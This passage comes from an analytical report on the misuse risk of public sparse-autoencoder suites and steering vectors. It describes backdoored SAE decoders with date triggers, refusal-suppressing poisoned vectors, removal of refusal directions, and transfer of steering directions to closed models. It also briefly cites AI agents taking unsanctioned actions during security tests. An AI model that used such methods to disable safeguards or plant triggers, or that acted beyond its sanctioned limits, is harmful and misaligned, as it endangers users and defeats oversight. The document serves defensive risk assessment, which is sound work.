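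The attack studies use judges to decide whether an answer is harmful, and a judge that doesn't check the facts could count a dangerous-sounding but useless answer as a success. The published compliance rates may therefore overstate how much practical help a steered model gives.

Goodfire has since withdrawn the service. In a note dated February 2026 on its original announcement, the company said it had deprecated the demo and the API, but gave no reason. People who had downloaded the SAEs could keep using them, but customers of the service had to find another way to steer. The 70B model card still refers readers to Ember's software for the feature labels, so the closure may have made the public SAE harder to search.

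### Tampered SAEs

An altered SAE can also harm the people who download it. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested this threat in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the user has a genuine model and controls the prompts and software, but downloads an altered SAE from an attacker who has no further access after publishing it. The user replaces the real activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, so the altered SAE can change what the later layers receive.

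They used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope and changed only the decoder, the half that turns features back into an activation. The encoder stayed the same, so any given activation still produced the same features at the same values. Someone who checked the SAE by looking at which passages activate each feature would find nothing wrong.

Ahlers and colleagues altered one SAE for each layer and tested it on 139 problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. The test payload was a harmless line of code that prints "Hello World". The altered SAEs had to make the models insert this line into answers to problems that didn't ask for it. With the original SAEs, the models never inserted it.

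| Model (Ahlers and colleagues) | Source of the SAEs | Layers tested | Answers with the inserted line, median layer | Lowest and highest layer | Median change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 | 34 | 92.4% | 84.2%, 98.6% | −1.4 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | *Qwen-Scope* | 28 | 87.8% | 66.9%, 95.0% | −0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 32 | 88.1% | 50.4%, 97.8% | +12.2 points |

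The last column compares the altered SAE with the original. Llama's score improved because the original SAEs had lowered it so much. The model solved 67.6 percent of the problems without an SAE, but only 20.1 percent with the original SAE at the median layer. The altered SAEs raised this to 33.8 percent, so a user who compared the two on programming problems would have preferred the altered one.

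Ahlers and colleagues also ran standard quality tests on three layers of each model. The main score, loss recovered, is 100 percent if the model predicts text as well with the SAE as without it, and 0 percent if the SAE is no better than deleting the activation. For Gemma and Llama, tampering changed this score by about half a percentage point or less. Reconstruction error rose by at most 4.17 percent in any model. Scores on two tests of how selectively users can edit features also hardly changed.

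For Qwen, loss recovered fell by 1.1, 3.7 and 16.3 percentage points at the three layers. Anyone with both files would easily notice the largest fall, from 76.8 to 60.5 percent. Without the original file, 60.5 percent wouldn't look suspicious, because the original scores at the other two layers were 21.5 and 63.8 percent.

A payload that appears in nearly every answer is easy to notice, so Ahlers and colleagues also altered SAEs to insert the line only when the prompt gave a particular year. At the best layer for Gemma, the line appeared with that year and not with the other year they tested on 98.6 percent of the problems. At the median layer, this happened on only 9 to 14 percent across the three models. An attacker could choose to tamper with the SAE for a layer where the trigger works, so the best layer may be a better guide to the danger than the median. But the researchers identified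 the best layer from a single training run and the same problems they used to score it, so its score may be partly luck.

The tests didn't include a harmful payload. The attack may also matter less for steering than it first appears, because it relies on replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Goodfire's service instead added back the part of the activation that the SAE missed, which cancels the tampering as long as the user changes no features.

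Suppose an attacker changes the third direction in the toy example from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.9). The reconstruction becomes 5 × (0.5, 0.9) = (2.5, 4.5), and a user who replaces the activation with the reconstruction passes this error to the later layers. The missing part becomes (0.9, −0.8), so a user who adds it back recovers the original activation, (3.4, 3.7). If that user then strengthens the third feature by two units, the edit adds (1.0, 1.8) instead of (1.2, 1.6). For this user, the tampering affects only the features they edit. Ahlers and colleagues didn't test steering with the missing part added back.

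People do replace activations when they measure an SAE's quality or use it as a defence, as Saiyed and colleagues did. They are less likely to do this in a working coding assistant, given how the original SAEs affected Llama.

This danger comes from trusting an extra file, so open weights alone don't create it. But an attacker who can publish files could also publish an altered model. In the same study, backdoors trained into the models inserted the line in 93.9 to 100 percent of answers, although those tests used more training problems and only 33 test problems. A tampered SAE is therefore most useful against people who are careful about where they get their model but less careful about where they get the SAE.

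### Poisoned steering vectors

People also share ready-made steering vectors and the example texts used to compute them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a vector for a harmless purpose, such as making a model answer in Spanish, along with its example texts. A user can recompute the vector from these texts and confirm that it matches, but the attacker has already replaced a few words in them, mostly with near-synonyms. The changes tilt the vector towards the direction that suppresses refusals.

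The experiments covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four advertised purposes for each model. With poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to between 20 and 55 percent of harmful prompts. With clean vectors, the rate was below 11 percent in seven of the eight cases and 25 percent in the other. On harmless prompts, the poisoned vectors worked about as well as the clean ones for their advertised purposes. A language model that checked the texts for signs of harm or tampering flagged only 17 of 960.

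Removing the refusal direction from a poisoned vector undid, on average, about 82 percent of the increase in harmful answers. It had much less effect on the ordinary trait vectors that Li and colleagues tested. This difference makes sense because Aidakhmetov and colleagues designed the poisoned vectors to point along the refusal direction. The check should therefore catch this attack, but it would probably miss a vector that weakens refusals in some other way, as most SAE features seem to.

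A malicious vector can also make a model safer in one respect while manipulating it in another. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built steering add-ons that promoted a brand and made the model refuse harmful requests more often. With one add-on, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned Coca-Cola in 97.8 percent of its answers to neutral consumer questions, up from 26.7 percent, while its refusal rate rose from 84 to 98 percent. A user who tested only refusals would conclude that the add-on worked well.

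They also audited eight software libraries for steering. None checked a digital signature or otherwise verified that a file was unaltered, and four could run code hidden in a file as soon as they loaded it. Such code could attack the user's computer directly, even if the file was never used for steering. Kroonen AI distributes its SAE in the .pt format, which can carry such code, though whether the code runs depends largely on the software that opens the file.

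### Checking a downloaded file

The simplest precaution is to download an SAE from its original publisher. Copies also circulate on other sites, such as the mirror of *Qwen-Scope* files run by the Chinese code-hosting site GitCode. There is no sign that anyone has altered those copies, but a user cannot tell from the description alone.

If the publisher posts a checksum for an SAE, users can check whether their copy has been altered by computing its checksum and comparing the two. A checksum is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the checksum. The publisher's checksum has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, since anyone who uploads an altered SAE can also upload a matching checksum. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the file to a key that only the publisher holds.

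Neither method shows that the original file is safe. The poisoned vectors would pass both if the attacker had published the original file. Checksums also help little with SAEs from individuals the user has no particular reason to trust.

Ahlers and colleagues therefore also recommend testing the model and the SAE together, and comparing the results with those from the model alone and from a trusted SAE. The tests should vary details that shouldn't matter, such as dates and formatting, because a hidden trigger might depend on one of them. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' results show that the tests should also include harmful requests. They can still miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try, and Ahlers and colleagues haven't measured how well any of these defences work against their altered SAEs.

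## Whether harm has been reported, and what silence shows

A single general web search on 4 December 2026 found no real-world harm traced to a public SAE suite. The search was for misuse of SAE steering in incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI. It could easily have missed a case, because web indexes run months behind events and the search didn't include news coverage, the threat reports that AI developers and government institutes publish, or an entry-by-entry check of the databases.

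An incident here means harm, or an attempt at harm, outside research. The experiments in earlier sections therefore don't count, even the one in which Korznikov and colleagues got harmful text from Goodfire's live service.

The results that did come back did not concern SAEs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* describes AI agents that reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests by a UK government institute. *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, appears to cover the same tests. It classes them as an incident even though the attempted harm failed, so misuse of a suite could also be listed there even if it caused no harm.

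Harm would appear in an incident database only if somebody reported it. MIT's incident tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a separate collection, relies mostly on public reporting, and its compilers say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept quiet about or never noticed. Even a reported case might not mention a suite, since the victim of a fraudulent email can't tell how the sender got a model to write it.

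### What people use instead

People who want an open model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered or retrain one themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues in which retraining undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. It also cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which about a hundred training examples were enough to undo safety training.

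Ready-made "uncensored" models are free. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counts 8,164 compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. These figures count repositories, so the same model can appear several times. A language model sorted the repositories, and nobody measured its error rate.

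Many makers of uncensored models remove the refusal direction, using the method that Arditi and colleagues described in June 2024. This took some knowledge of a model's internals until a tool released in late 2025 reduced it to a single command. Makers published about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

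The main suites cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which are also the most common starting points for uncensored models. The three families account for roughly 70 percent of the uncensored repositories, based on 10a Labs' percentages. So someone who wants an unrestricted model from one of these families can usually find one without using a suite.

Uncensored models also seem to do what their makers advertise. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. The strongest SAE feature that Korznikov and colleagues sampled reached 35 percent, although on a different test.

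People have built working services on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such a model, and classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 52 web-based services running on uncensored models, for uses including erotic role-play and malicious code. They also found 32 listings related to these models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

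### Downloads of models and suites

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The total overstates the demand for models with their safeguards removed, because the study also counts models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded, at over 19 million, is the original Mistral 7B base model.

The download counts for SAEs are much lower. Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, the file that Korznikov and colleagues used, had 58 downloads in a month, according to a copy of its page from August 2026. In June, Goodfire's listing showed 64 for that SAE and 55 for the one for Llama 3.3 70B. If the 8B file had been downloaded 60 times a month since its release in January 2025, the total by August 2026 would be about 1,200. Each of Lin and colleagues' 25 most popular models had more than 800 times that total.

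Goodfire's two files may not be typical. The search found no download counts for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or the Qwen team's suite, and Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, another set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, one of the main Gemma Scope repositories, had 14 likes in September 2025, and Goodfire's 8B SAE had 43 in June 2026. Likes are a crude measure, but these counts don't suggest a mass audience.

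Download counts also miss some of the use, because Lieberum and colleagues link to an online demo where people can explore Gemma Scope's features without downloading anything. A capable attacker needs only one copy, so the number of downloads matters less than what a copy would let that attacker do that they couldn't do already.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to answer that question for open models. An analyst first names a specific threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the release. The analyst next looks for evidence that the release adds risk, considers how easily new defences could cope, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found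 six incomplete.

They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made it much easier for non-experts to target a specific person, and there had already been several real cases.

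The most obvious threat from releasing a suite is that someone who has downloaded a Llama, Gemma or Qwen model will use the suite to make it answer requests it normally refuses. This risk is already high without the suite, because that person can get an uncensored version of the model for free. Most of the remaining defences, such as spam filters, criminal law and takedowns by hosting sites, lie outside the model and are equally effective whether or not the attacker used an SAE.

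Takedowns have limited effect. One account that 10a Labs tracked had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models before it disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that copies still circulate. Copies of a sparse autoencoder suite would also keep circulating after its publisher withdrew it.

There is little evidence that a suite gives attackers added ability. In the published tests, features from a suite haven't weakened refusals more than the best method that needs only the model's weights. A suite saves an attacker the cost of training an SAE, estimated in the previous section at $1,000 to $1,600 for a large one. But that saving matters only to someone who needs an SAE, and the other ways of removing refusals are free or cost less than $200. The marginal risk of a suite therefore looks close to zero for this threat.

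That conclusion depends on the threat. The risk from tampered SAEs comes from the practice of sharing SAE files, so an attacker couldn't use an uncensored model instead. A suite might also help someone search for weaknesses they hadn't thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, warns that attackers may use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. A labelled catalogue of features could conceivably speed up that search, but the studies of public suites described earlier didn't measure this.

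Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't account for risks nobody has thought of. It also doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't a complete guide to whether to release something.

NTIA, the US agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, counts a risk as marginal only if open weights make it greater than closed weights do, it exceeds the risk from other technology, and future releases would add to what is already public. By analogy, a new suite would have to add something to the existing suites and uncensored models. But NTIA also says that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. It recommended monitoring open weights for now rather than restricting them.

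The other qualification is that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a lot. This accumulation matters little while SAE suites add almost nothing to what people can do with the weights alone, but it would matter more if SAEs became much better editing tools.

Newer guidance comes closer to describing a test that a suite's publisher could run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to test before release what an attacker could turn a model into, and includes steering among the methods to try. It also calls for new tests after certain changes, such as new training methods or a different form of release. Publishing a suite isn't on that list, although it gives users a new way to alter the model. A publisher could run the same attacks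 with and without the suite and report the difference.

### Reasons to expect silence

If harm would probably have come to light, a lack of reported harm is evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on policy for open-weight models, notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but says this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Taken literally, that goes too far. Harm from the suites, though, might not have come to light, for several reasons.

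Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model can't monitor how people use it or trace misuse back to its source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such misuse "unmonitorable". An attacker who steers a downloaded model with a downloaded SAE on a private machine is just as hard to observe.

The suite's role in an attack could also go unnoticed. Somebody might use an SAE to find a useful direction, build the edit permanently into the weights and publish the result as one more uncensored model, whose users would never handle the SAE. 10a Labs found no indication of the technique in the metadata of 21 percent of the original uncensored models, so some of those could have been made this way.

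Few people have the skill to use a suite well, because selecting features takes testing on a running model and the labels are often misleading. This makes widespread direct use unlikely, but it offers less protection than it seems to because, as Tse and colleagues observe, ordinary users can rely on modified models that more skilled people have made and shared.

The covered models are also small or old. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from December 2024. None of the main suites covers a model like GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model whose developer, Z.AI, gave vetted security partners access first because of its potential for misuse. McGrath and colleagues argued that the models Goodfire covered can't help much with a biological weapon. If that is true of all the covered models, steering them won't produce an incident of that kind.

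But small models are useful enough for other kinds of misuse. In 10a Labs' data, 41 percent of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the range that runs most easily on home computers. So the size of the covered models could explain an absence of catastrophes, but it doesn't explain an absence of fraud or malware.

Unlike the other reasons for the lack of reports, the availability of easier methods also affects the risk itself. If attackers ignore the suites because uncensored models serve them better, there will be no incidents to report and the suites will have added little risk. The other reasons only explain how real harm could stay hidden.

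### Why a large effect should have shown

The lack of reported harm is still some evidence that the risk is low. DeepMind published Gemma Scope in August 2024, so a large suite has been public for more than two years. Researchers have used the public SAEs in many studies of refusals and jailbreaks. They can easily test a new attack on public sets of harmful requests, and a feature-based method that clearly beat the refusal direction would make a notable paper. Even defensive work, such as that of O'Brien and colleagues, might have found one.

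The refusal-direction method also came out of interpretability research, and it appeared only two months before Gemma Scope. It worked well and was cheap to run, and within two years people had automated it and were publishing hundreds of altered models a month, often naming the technique in the model's description. 10a Labs lists removing refusal directions, retraining and merging models among the ways people produce uncensored models, and doesn't mention SAEs. If features from a suite were a much better way to remove refusals, some of these people would probably have switched to them and said so.

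The comparison is incomplete because both 10a Labs and Lin and colleagues were looking for uncensored models, so they could have missed an application that steers an ordinary model with SAE features while it runs. The image models that Kapoor and colleagues examined quickly caused visible harm, but they are an even less exact parallel because their victims could see the images, whereas a victim of steered text would see nothing unusual.

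The published studies also have limits. Most measure refusals, usually on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and researchers who found a dangerous method might choose not to publish it. The studies are still better evidence than the lack of reported incidents, because they tested the suites directly.

### How far silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a lack of reports should change someone's mind. Let R be the claim that the suites add serious risk, and S the fact that nobody has found a reported incident:

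P(R | S) = P(S | R) P(R) / [P(S | R) P(R) + P(S | not R) P(not R)]

P(R) is the probability, before considering the silence, that the suites add serious risk, and P(S | R) is the probability of silence if they do. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent belief in R. They think silence would be 90 percent likely even if R were true, and certain if it were false. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, 20 involve serious risk and 18 of those are silent. The other 80 are all silent. Serious risk therefore accounts for 18 of the 98 silent possibilities:

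0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80) ≈ 18%

Belief has fallen by only two points. If silence were just 30 percent likely under serious risk, the result would be quite different:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.80) ≈ 7%

To choose between these figures, it helps to split the chance of finding an incident into stages. Harm must have happened by now, someone must have noticed it, someone must have traced it to a suite, and a search must have found the report. If serious risk made the chances of these 80, 60, 40 and 50 percent in turn, the chance of finding an incident would be:

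0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 10%

Silence would then be about 90 percent likely. For silence to be only 30 percent likely, the chance of finding an incident would have to be 70 percent. Each of the four stages would then need a chance of at least 70 percent, and their average would have to exceed 90 percent. Such high chances are hard to believe for the third stage, because traces of a suite's part in an attack could easily disappear, and for the fourth, because the search covered so little. The first calculation is therefore more realistic. A thorough search of the databases, threat reports and news would make silence more informative, but it couldn't make harm easier to trace to a suite.

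The starting belief matters much more than the silence does, unless silence would be surprising:

| Starting belief in serious risk | If silence would be 90% likely despite the risk | If silence would be 30% likely despite the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 18% | 7% |
| 50% | 47% | 23% |

The published studies justify a second, larger change. Suppose the studies so far had a 30 percent chance of failing to show a serious added risk if the suites posed one, and were certain to show none if they didn't. Someone who put the probability of serious added risk at 18 percent after considering the silence would then lower it to about 6 percent.

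This second step assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent, which they may not be. If the danger came from something other than refusals, such as finding weaknesses that carry over to other models, both the studies and the incident reports could miss it, in which case 6 percent would be too low.

These figures also apply only to suites for models that are already public. NTIA cautions that research on released models offers relatively little evidence about the risks of future ones, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a release.

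## What carries over to a closed model's artifacts

The evidence so far comes from models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model could publish SAEs or transcoders for it while keeping its weights secret. Two differences from the open-weight case would then affect the risk, one raising it and the other lowering it.

A closed model's artifacts would be harder to use, because someone who can only send prompts to the model can't read or add to its activations.

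But the main argument that suites add little risk would not hold for a closed model. Someone with Llama's weights can already remove the refusal direction, retrain the model or download an uncensored copy, so a suite adds risk only if it works better than those methods. None of them works on a model whose weights are secret, unless the developer offers retraining as a service, so whatever a suite for that model revealed would be new. The model might also be far more capable than the ones the open suites cover, so McGrath and colleagues' argument that Llama is too weak to help with a biological weapon might not apply. Jailbreak prompts do work on closed models, so a closed model's suite would have to improve on them to add risk.

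### What the files disclose

Each direction in an SAE has as many numbers as the model's activations, so the file reveals the model's width. A full suite also reveals the number of layers. Competitors might want to know this, but it is of little use to somebody planning a fraud.

Transcoders would disclose more, because many of their features resemble individual neurons in the host model. For a closed model, such features would be very rough copies of secret weights. In their stricter test, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a cosine similarity above 0.7 as a match, and a feature at that threshold captures only about half of a neuron's direction (0.7² = 0.49). A transcoder suite also wouldn't be a working copy of the model, because it lacks the attention blocks.

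The labels might suggest which subjects the model represents in detail, but they also depend on the text used to train the SAE. Goodfire's crime features came from public chatbot conversations, so a label about a dangerous subject doesn't show that the model contains any useful information about it.

### Text access only

Someone with only text access to a closed model could read the feature labels and measure which features point in similar directions, but couldn't test what any feature does. This is a serious handicap because labels on open models are often misleading, and a closed model's labels would probably be just as unreliable. The compliance rates from steering experiments wouldn't apply, since this person couldn't steer the model.

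A suite might still help an attacker write prompts. Researchers have used SAEs to study how refusals work and why jailbreaks succeed, and an attacker could apply those findings through text alone. But the researchers got them by reading activations, and an attacker with only the files would have to guess. Ordinary prompting is also hard to outperform. In Cywiński and colleagues' word game, guessing from the hints alone found more of the secret words than using the SAE with full access to the activations.

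It may also be possible to turn a direction into text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for a string that, when added to a prompt, gives a model roughly the activations that a steering vector would produce. The search reads and compares activations at four layers, so a person with only text access to a closed model would have to run it on another model and hope that the string also worked on the closed one. In the tests by Saiyed and colleagues, strings tuned on one open model usually failed on another.

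### Hosted steering

Hosted steering lets customers change a closed model's activations without having its weights, so more of the open-model evidence applies. Korznikov and colleagues got harmful text from Goodfire's service using a feature with an innocuous label, and a closed model's service could fail in the same way.

A limit on steering strength might not stop steering from breaking refusals. At the strength used in the main tests, Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1 percent, yet steering with features and random directions still broke 4.6 percent of refusals on average. An operator who allowed any strength that left the model's answers intact would have allowed this one. The rate for random directions also varied widely by subject, from 0.1 percent for sexual content and economic harm to 13 percent for fraud and deception, so an operator who tested only a few subjects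 could miss those where refusals break most often. Restricting customers to late layers looks more promising because random directions had much less effect there, although late layers may also be poor places for legitimate steering.

The comparison with better methods doesn't carry over to a closed model. An attacker with an open model has no reason to use a feature that breaks 35 percent of refusals, because removing the refusal direction works better. But a customer of a hosted service can't compute that direction without access to activations, so the same feature might be the best steering tool available to them.

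Finding that feature would be harder, though. The most effective ways of selecting refusal features also start from a direction computed from activations, and Korznikov and colleagues found their feature on their own copy of Llama. With a closed model, they would have had to test features on the service itself, where the operator could notice somebody sending the same harmful requests hundreds of times and steering a different feature each time.

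Customers wouldn't need the SAE file for any of this if the service listed the features and applied them. The file would add the feature directions, which matter most if the service also reports feature values. Someone with both the file and a full list of values could use the decoder to reconstruct the closed model's activations at that layer, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. A developer could limit this by reporting only a few of the values.

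### Weights obtained later

A closed model's weights might leak, or the developer might release them years later. Anyone who has the weights could then do everything people now do with Llama, so nearly all the open-model findings would apply, including those on refusals.

The suite would save its user the cost of training an SAE, which grows with the size of the model. For a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and has activations of 12,288 numbers, the rules of thumb in the earlier cost estimate give about 19 billion operations per token to train an SAE with 131,000 features, plus 100 to 200 billion to run the model. The total is eight or nine times that for Gemma 2 9B, or roughly $8,000 to $15,000 for one SAE. Someone able to run such a model could probably afford this.

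An SAE for a smaller related model could reduce the computation needed to train one for a larger model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, converted a small model's SAE for use in a larger model, then continued training it. Reaching high quality this way took 30 to 50 percent less computation than training from scratch.

Tampered files would also become dangerous again once people had the weights. Yan and colleagues describe an attacker who reads the activations of popular open models, adapts a malicious add-on to each, and publishes the versions as a package. While a model stays closed, an outside attacker can't build the add-on this way, and victims have no copy of the model to load it into.

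### A related open model

Some developers release the weights of one model family and keep those of another private, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. Someone who downloads the open model can steer it, read its activations and remove its refusal direction, so the open-model findings apply to it. Those findings help with the closed model only if the two models work in similar ways and the person can transfer results from one to the other.

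One way to do this is to develop a jailbreak prompt on the relative and try it on the closed model, which doesn't require the closed model's suite. The suite would matter more if it showed which of the relative's features also exist in the closed model, but comparing features requires converting directions from one model to the other.

Conversion is necessary because separately trained models can represent the same concepts in different coordinates. In the toy example, the third feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a second model has the same concepts but with the axes turned by 90 degrees, this concept's direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and copying (0.6, 0.8) into that model would steer it at a right angle to the concept. This kind of transfer failed in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), where a refusal vector copied from LLaDA 8B, a model that generates text by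 filling in masked words, had no measurable effect on refusals in Llama 3 8B. According to *SEMASIA* (2026), a classifier built for one model's representations also fails on another's unless someone aligns the two.

### Moving directions between models

Most methods learn the conversion by running the same text through both models and fitting a matrix W and an offset b:

x_R ≈ W x_S + b

Here x_S is the activation in the source model, and x_R is the activation in the receiving model. A direction v becomes Wv, without the offset, because a direction has no position.

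Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, transferred directions linked to harmful tool calls from smaller models to larger ones in three model families. A tool call is a command that a model sends to other software, such as a program that filters job applicants. In each family, they computed a direction in a smaller model, converted it with a map fitted on harmless prompts, and used it to steer a larger model. They counted a response as unsafe if it proposed a harmful call, even if the accompanying text refused. The table shows how much steering changed the share of unsafe responses, in percentage points, with 800 responses per condition.

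| Models (Bonás and colleagues) | Adding the moved direction | Adding a direction computed in the larger model | Subtracting the moved direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | Not used |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

A direction moved from one model to another can work, but the results vary too much to predict how well one would work in a new model. On Qwen, the direction moved from the smaller model did far better than the one computed in the larger model. Both Qwen models rarely made unsafe calls without steering, so there was little data for either direction, and chance may explain part of the gap.

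A control also casts doubt on the Llama result. Bonás and colleagues shuffled the labels showing which prompts had led to unsafe calls and computed a direction from the shuffled data. That direction raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the moved direction did. The moved direction's effect may therefore have little to do with what it captured about unsafe behaviour. Simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the effect either, since random directions changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in any of the larger models. Estimates of the reduction in Llama's unsafe calls also ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on the judge.

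All three transfers required access to the larger model. The map needed that model's activations on the harmless prompts, and the researchers chose the steering strength by observing how the model behaved.

Directions can also transfer between model families. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used about a thousand prompts to fit maps between seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, covering every pair both ways. On three sets of harmful requests, their maps transferred refusal-suppressing vectors better than five alternative methods. A vector computed in the steered model itself served as the upper bound. They note that the method requires activations from both models, so only a closed model's provider could use it on that model.

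Other papers report small losses from moving a direction between models. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated steering vectors scored 5.6 points lower than native ones on the paper's measure of faithfulness. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, found that a refusal vector moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B had the same effect as a native one. But they tested only 15 answers at each steering strength, so they could have missed a sizeable difference. They also mention a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), which got mixed or negative results with linear maps and mainly used more complicated ones.

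Moving a whole SAE works less well. When Chen and colleagues moved one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the moved SAE can't cover every direction in the larger model, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions compared with 2,304 in the smaller one. Language-switching vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. In a separate test on GPT-2, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A small open relative may therefore reveal least about the specialised knowledge that makes a more capable closed model dangerous.

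The two models don't have to come from the same developer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that models trained separately on different languages, some by different research groups, could be aligned by running translated sentences through both. A related model from the same developer may be easier to align, but a developer that kept its own models closed wouldn't rule out comparison with another developer's models.

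### Without the closed model's activations

An outsider can't record a closed model's activations, so can't use methods that need them. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between two models without activations, using their unembedding tables, which turn a final vector into a score for each token. Models in the same family share a vocabulary, so each token provides a matched pair of vectors. Steering vectors mapped from Llama 3 1B and 3B could steer the 8B model's choices on two-option questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal.

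But the unembedding table is part of the weights, so a closed model's developer would keep it secret too. A service that returns detailed word probabilities might leak some information about the table, so a developer would need to check this before releasing artifacts. The method may also work better for some families than others, because the Gemma 2 models' tables were much less alike than the Llama 3 models' tables. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) later used the same method to move a vector to a 14-billion-parameter model. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had earlier used word embeddings to move a related kind of steering from GPT-2 large to other models.

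*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) requires even less access. Its method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings (vectors that represent whole passages) without matched pairs or access to the model that produced them. But it still needs a collection of vectors from the unknown model, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't provide.

A published suite would provide vectors of a different kind, namely the feature directions. Bello and colleagues tested whether a linear map could relate two such sets, using Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 2B and 9B models. They took the small error as strong evidence that it could, but the numbers don't support this. Each dictionary has 16,384 directions. If each direction has length 1, as is customary, their squared lengths add up to 16,384. The reported error is about 114, which leaves 114² ≈ 13,000 unexplained, or 79 percent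 of the total. A fit to random directions of length 1 would leave about as much:

1 − 3,584/16,384 ≈ 78%

The fit therefore seems to have done no better than chance. Bello and colleagues report much larger errors for random matrices, though perhaps because those matrices contained larger numbers. The fit was probably poor because the two dictionaries list their features in unrelated orders, so it paired features that don't correspond.

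Pairing features by label might work better, though unreliable labels would produce many bad pairs. If it did work, someone with a related open model could learn more from a closed model's suite than the lack of activations suggests. Even then, they could only study approximate versions of the closed model's features in the open model and look for prompts that affect both, because they couldn't insert a direction into the closed model.

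### What open suites can establish

Open suites are well suited to questions about the tools because researchers can run every control. They can compare features with random directions, check whether filtered SAEs can still be used to break refusals, and test SAEs against simpler steering vectors. The answers shouldn't depend on whether the weights are secret, but they might depend on the size of the model. In Li and colleagues' tests of Qwen models, the effect of steering on jailbreaks varied with model size.

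Experiments that assume full access can't show how useful a suite is to someone without the weights. The lack of reported harm is also uninformative here, because people who can download an uncensored Llama have little reason to try a suite. For someone with only text access, the useful comparison is between prompting with and without the suite. Cywiński and colleagues' experiments are a partial precedent because they compared methods that need different levels of access. But their SAE method used activations, which a text-only user couldn't access.

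### Testing an open model as if it were closed

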